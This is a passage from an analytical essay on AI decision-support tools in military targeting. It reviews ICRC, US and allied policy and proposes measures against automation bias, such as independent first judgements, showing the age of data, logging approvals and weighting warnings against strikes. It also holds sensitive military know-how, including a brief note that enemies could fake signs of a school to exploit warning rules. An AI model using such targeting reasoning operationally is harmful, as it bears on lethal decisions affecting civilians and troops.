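The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (11 April 2025) gives the most detailed advice on decision support. It responds to a request for views in UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, a non-binding resolution that supported applying international law to military AI. The ICRC repeats that people must make the legal determinations and must not rely on a single output. It adds that armed forces should use a system only for tasks and settings in which they have specifically tested it, and should retest it after any change that alters what it does.

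The ban on relying on a single output is a good minimum, but an officer could comply by opening a second program that reads the same database. Requiring a source that does not share the first program's likely mistakes would be more useful. The ICRC calls its recommendations preliminary. Some restate existing duties, while others, such as slowing down parts of the planning process, go further.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, also covers decision support. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding.

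The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the Pentagon's own organisations and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not cover advisory software, which IAPS criticises. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by early September) and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should change. The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

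CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the update should cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drone or missile that strikes. But its proposed definition still covers only software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A system that ranks 50 buildings and waits for an officer to approve each one would remain outside the definition, even if the officer approved all 50 within a minute.

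A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, 2026). That is consistent with the law of war, but it does not settle how much checking by the operator is enough. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with more specific rules. It would require human judgement, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a database of failures and near misses (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). According to NOTUS, the bill does not explain what the required human judgement would look like. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, and neither version was law that summer.

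Allied governments use similar phrases. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several of them. British defence policy from November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement in favour of "meaningful human control", but the statement was about autonomous weapons.

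| Text | Covers advisory software? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 protocol | Yes, because it covers every attack | Binds states that ratified it |
| Resolution 79/239 (2024) | Yes | Not binding |
| Red Cross recommendations (2025) | Yes, in detail | Advice |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Yes | Political commitment |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | No, weapon systems only | Binds the Pentagon |
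| Statement by 42 states (2025) | No, autonomous weapons | States' position |
| Senate draft (June 2026) | Yes, for planning attacks | None unless enacted |

An officer who reads all of these learns that a person must judge, but not whether 90% is enough or what to do when the label doesn't match the video. Armed forces have to settle these questions in their own procedures.

### Measures against over-reliance

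None of the experiments with aircraft, drones or filmed scenes compared people with and without any of the usual safeguards, so the evidence for those safeguards is indirect.

One measure is to have officers record their own judgement before they see the software's. Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments did this, and many still changed their answers, so it does not prevent deference. Those experiments cannot show whether it reduces deference, because no participants saw the advice before giving their first answer. A better argument for the measure is that a judgement made without seeing the software's label is separate evidence. If the officer writes "clinic" and the software then labels the building "command post", the force has a record of the conflict and can send the target to someone else. This works when the officer can examine the evidence, such as video of a building,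 but hardly at all when the software derived its label from thousands of phone records.

Displaying the age and source of the data takes little effort, and the Minab strike is a strong reason to do it. The ICRC asks developers to let users see how current the underlying data is and how much weight the system gives it. If 2% of a town's military buildings pass into civilian use each year, an entry that was certainly right at first has only an 87% chance of still being right after seven years (0.98⁷). The screen should show the date of the latest evidence. A "last reviewed" date could mislead, because American staff reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019 without correcting its entry. It is still unknown whether a busy officer would act on an old date.

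The drone experiment suggested that more time for review helps only if the officer has something left to examine. An extra ten minutes is most useful when the officer can use it to move a drone or telephone a unit near the target. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", or slowing down at chosen points to leave time for deliberation. Commanders have a reason to resist this, since speed is often why they bought the software. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

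Officers who approve strikes nearly always have the power to refuse them, at least on paper, but whether they use it depends on how hard it is to refuse. If a refusal requires a written explanation and an approval requires one click, a tired officer will be tempted to approve. A force could require a one-sentence explanation for both. In a flight-simulator experiment that Cummings describes, people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors, which gives this idea some support. But the requirement will not help an officer whose superiors want 100 approvals by evening, because every refusal will count as a failure to meet the target.

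The evidence for training is weaker than its popularity suggests. The West Point cadets did better than civilians, but training may not be the reason. The ICRC wants users to learn how a system produces its outputs, how an enemy might deceive it and how automation bias affects people, and then to practise in realistic exercises. In an exercise, instructors can plant wrong advice and show officers afterwards what they missed. Planting wrong advice in a live operation would be dangerous because somebody might strike the false target.

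Logs of overrides can reveal a pattern, though too late to prevent the strikes they record. The ICRC recommends reviews after operations that examine both the system's reliability and how users responded to it, with a process for suspending a system until its makers have fixed it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* proposes "responsible AI officers" in military units, who would document software flaws and users' mistakes much as the services already report accidents. The recordings from the Vincennes show how useful such data can be. However, someone has to review the logs, and Liang reports that a two-thirds budget cut was proposed for the Pentagon office that the Senate draft would put in charge of testing these systems.

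A log that records only overrides leaves out approvals, where over-reliance is most likely to occur. The log should at least include the officer's first judgement, the time spent and the evidence opened.

If a force could adopt only two of these measures, it should probably choose the independent first judgement and the display of data sources, because both can give a commander new information about the target. Time and training mainly help people use information they already have.

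### Giving warnings more weight

Arkin's governor could stop an attack but not start one. A similar rule for advisory software would give a warning against an attack more weight than a recommendation to attack. The argument for it starts from the different costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the target is military, C the harm of striking a civilian site and M the harm of letting a real target go. Attacking does less expected harm than holding fire only when

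*p* > C ÷ (C + M)

If striking a clinic is nine times as bad as letting a command post go, the commander needs to be more than 90% confident that the target is a command post, or more than 95% if it is 19 times as bad. Like the exchange rate *k*, the ratio of C to M is a moral and legal choice that the software cannot make.

This argument supports a high threshold for attacking, but not treating a warning as more accurate than it is. Suppose two independent systems flag a building and confidence is 99%. A third system, equally accurate and independent, classifies the building as civilian. The odds fall from 81 to 1 to 9 to 1, and confidence falls to 90%. With a threshold of 95%, that single warning stops the attack, although the calculation gave it the same weight as each flag. If the software also exaggerated its warnings, it would count the harm of killing civilians twice. Users might also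 count it twice, since participants in the drone experiments were already less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

The law also favors restraint, since people must be presumed civilians in cases of doubt and unlawful attacks must be called off. No rule requires a commander to attack because a program recommends it.

The weight of a missing warning depends on whether the system could check the site. If a system that would recognise 90% of civilian sites has examined a building and not flagged it, that is evidence that the building is military. If the system had no information about the site, the lack of a warning is almost no evidence. The screen should therefore distinguish "no civilians found" from "unable to check", which also matters for the checks added to Maven after Minab.

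The strongest objection to letting every warning stop a strike is that some strikes protect troops. Suppose commanders propose 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on civilian sites. A warning system catches 40 of those 50 but also wrongly warns against 95 of the 950 real targets. With four people at each civilian site, stopping every strike it warns against might save 160 lives, and would also spare the 95 real targets. That probably does little harm if they are parked lorries, but if they are mortars shelling friendly troops, and each kills two soldiers before someone stops it another way, 190 soldiers die.

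The rule should therefore depend on what happens if the commander waits. For a target on next week's list, a warning could block the strike until someone finds new evidence that answers it. A unit under fire cannot wait for that, so the warning could appear with alternatives such as a smaller weapon, smoke or a withdrawal, and the commander could go ahead at once but would have to explain the decision afterwards. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions would still apply, so danger to the unit would not by itself make the strike lawful. Commanders might be tempted to describe every target as urgent, so reviewers would need to compare those descriptions with what was happening at the time.

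Enemy fighters could also exploit the rule. If they learn that signs of a school reliably stop American strikes, some will paint those signs on ammunition stores. This is a reason to let new evidence, such as video of rockets going into the building, override a warning. Most buildings that look like schools are schools, though, so the risk of deception is a poor reason to ignore warnings in general.

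Warnings can protect troops too. In a June 2026 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons and from targeting recommendations (Gallego, 2026). When a Patriot system labeled a British Tornado a missile, a warning that it might be a friendly aircraft could have saved the two men aboard. But if the label had been right, hesitating could have killed the battery's crew.
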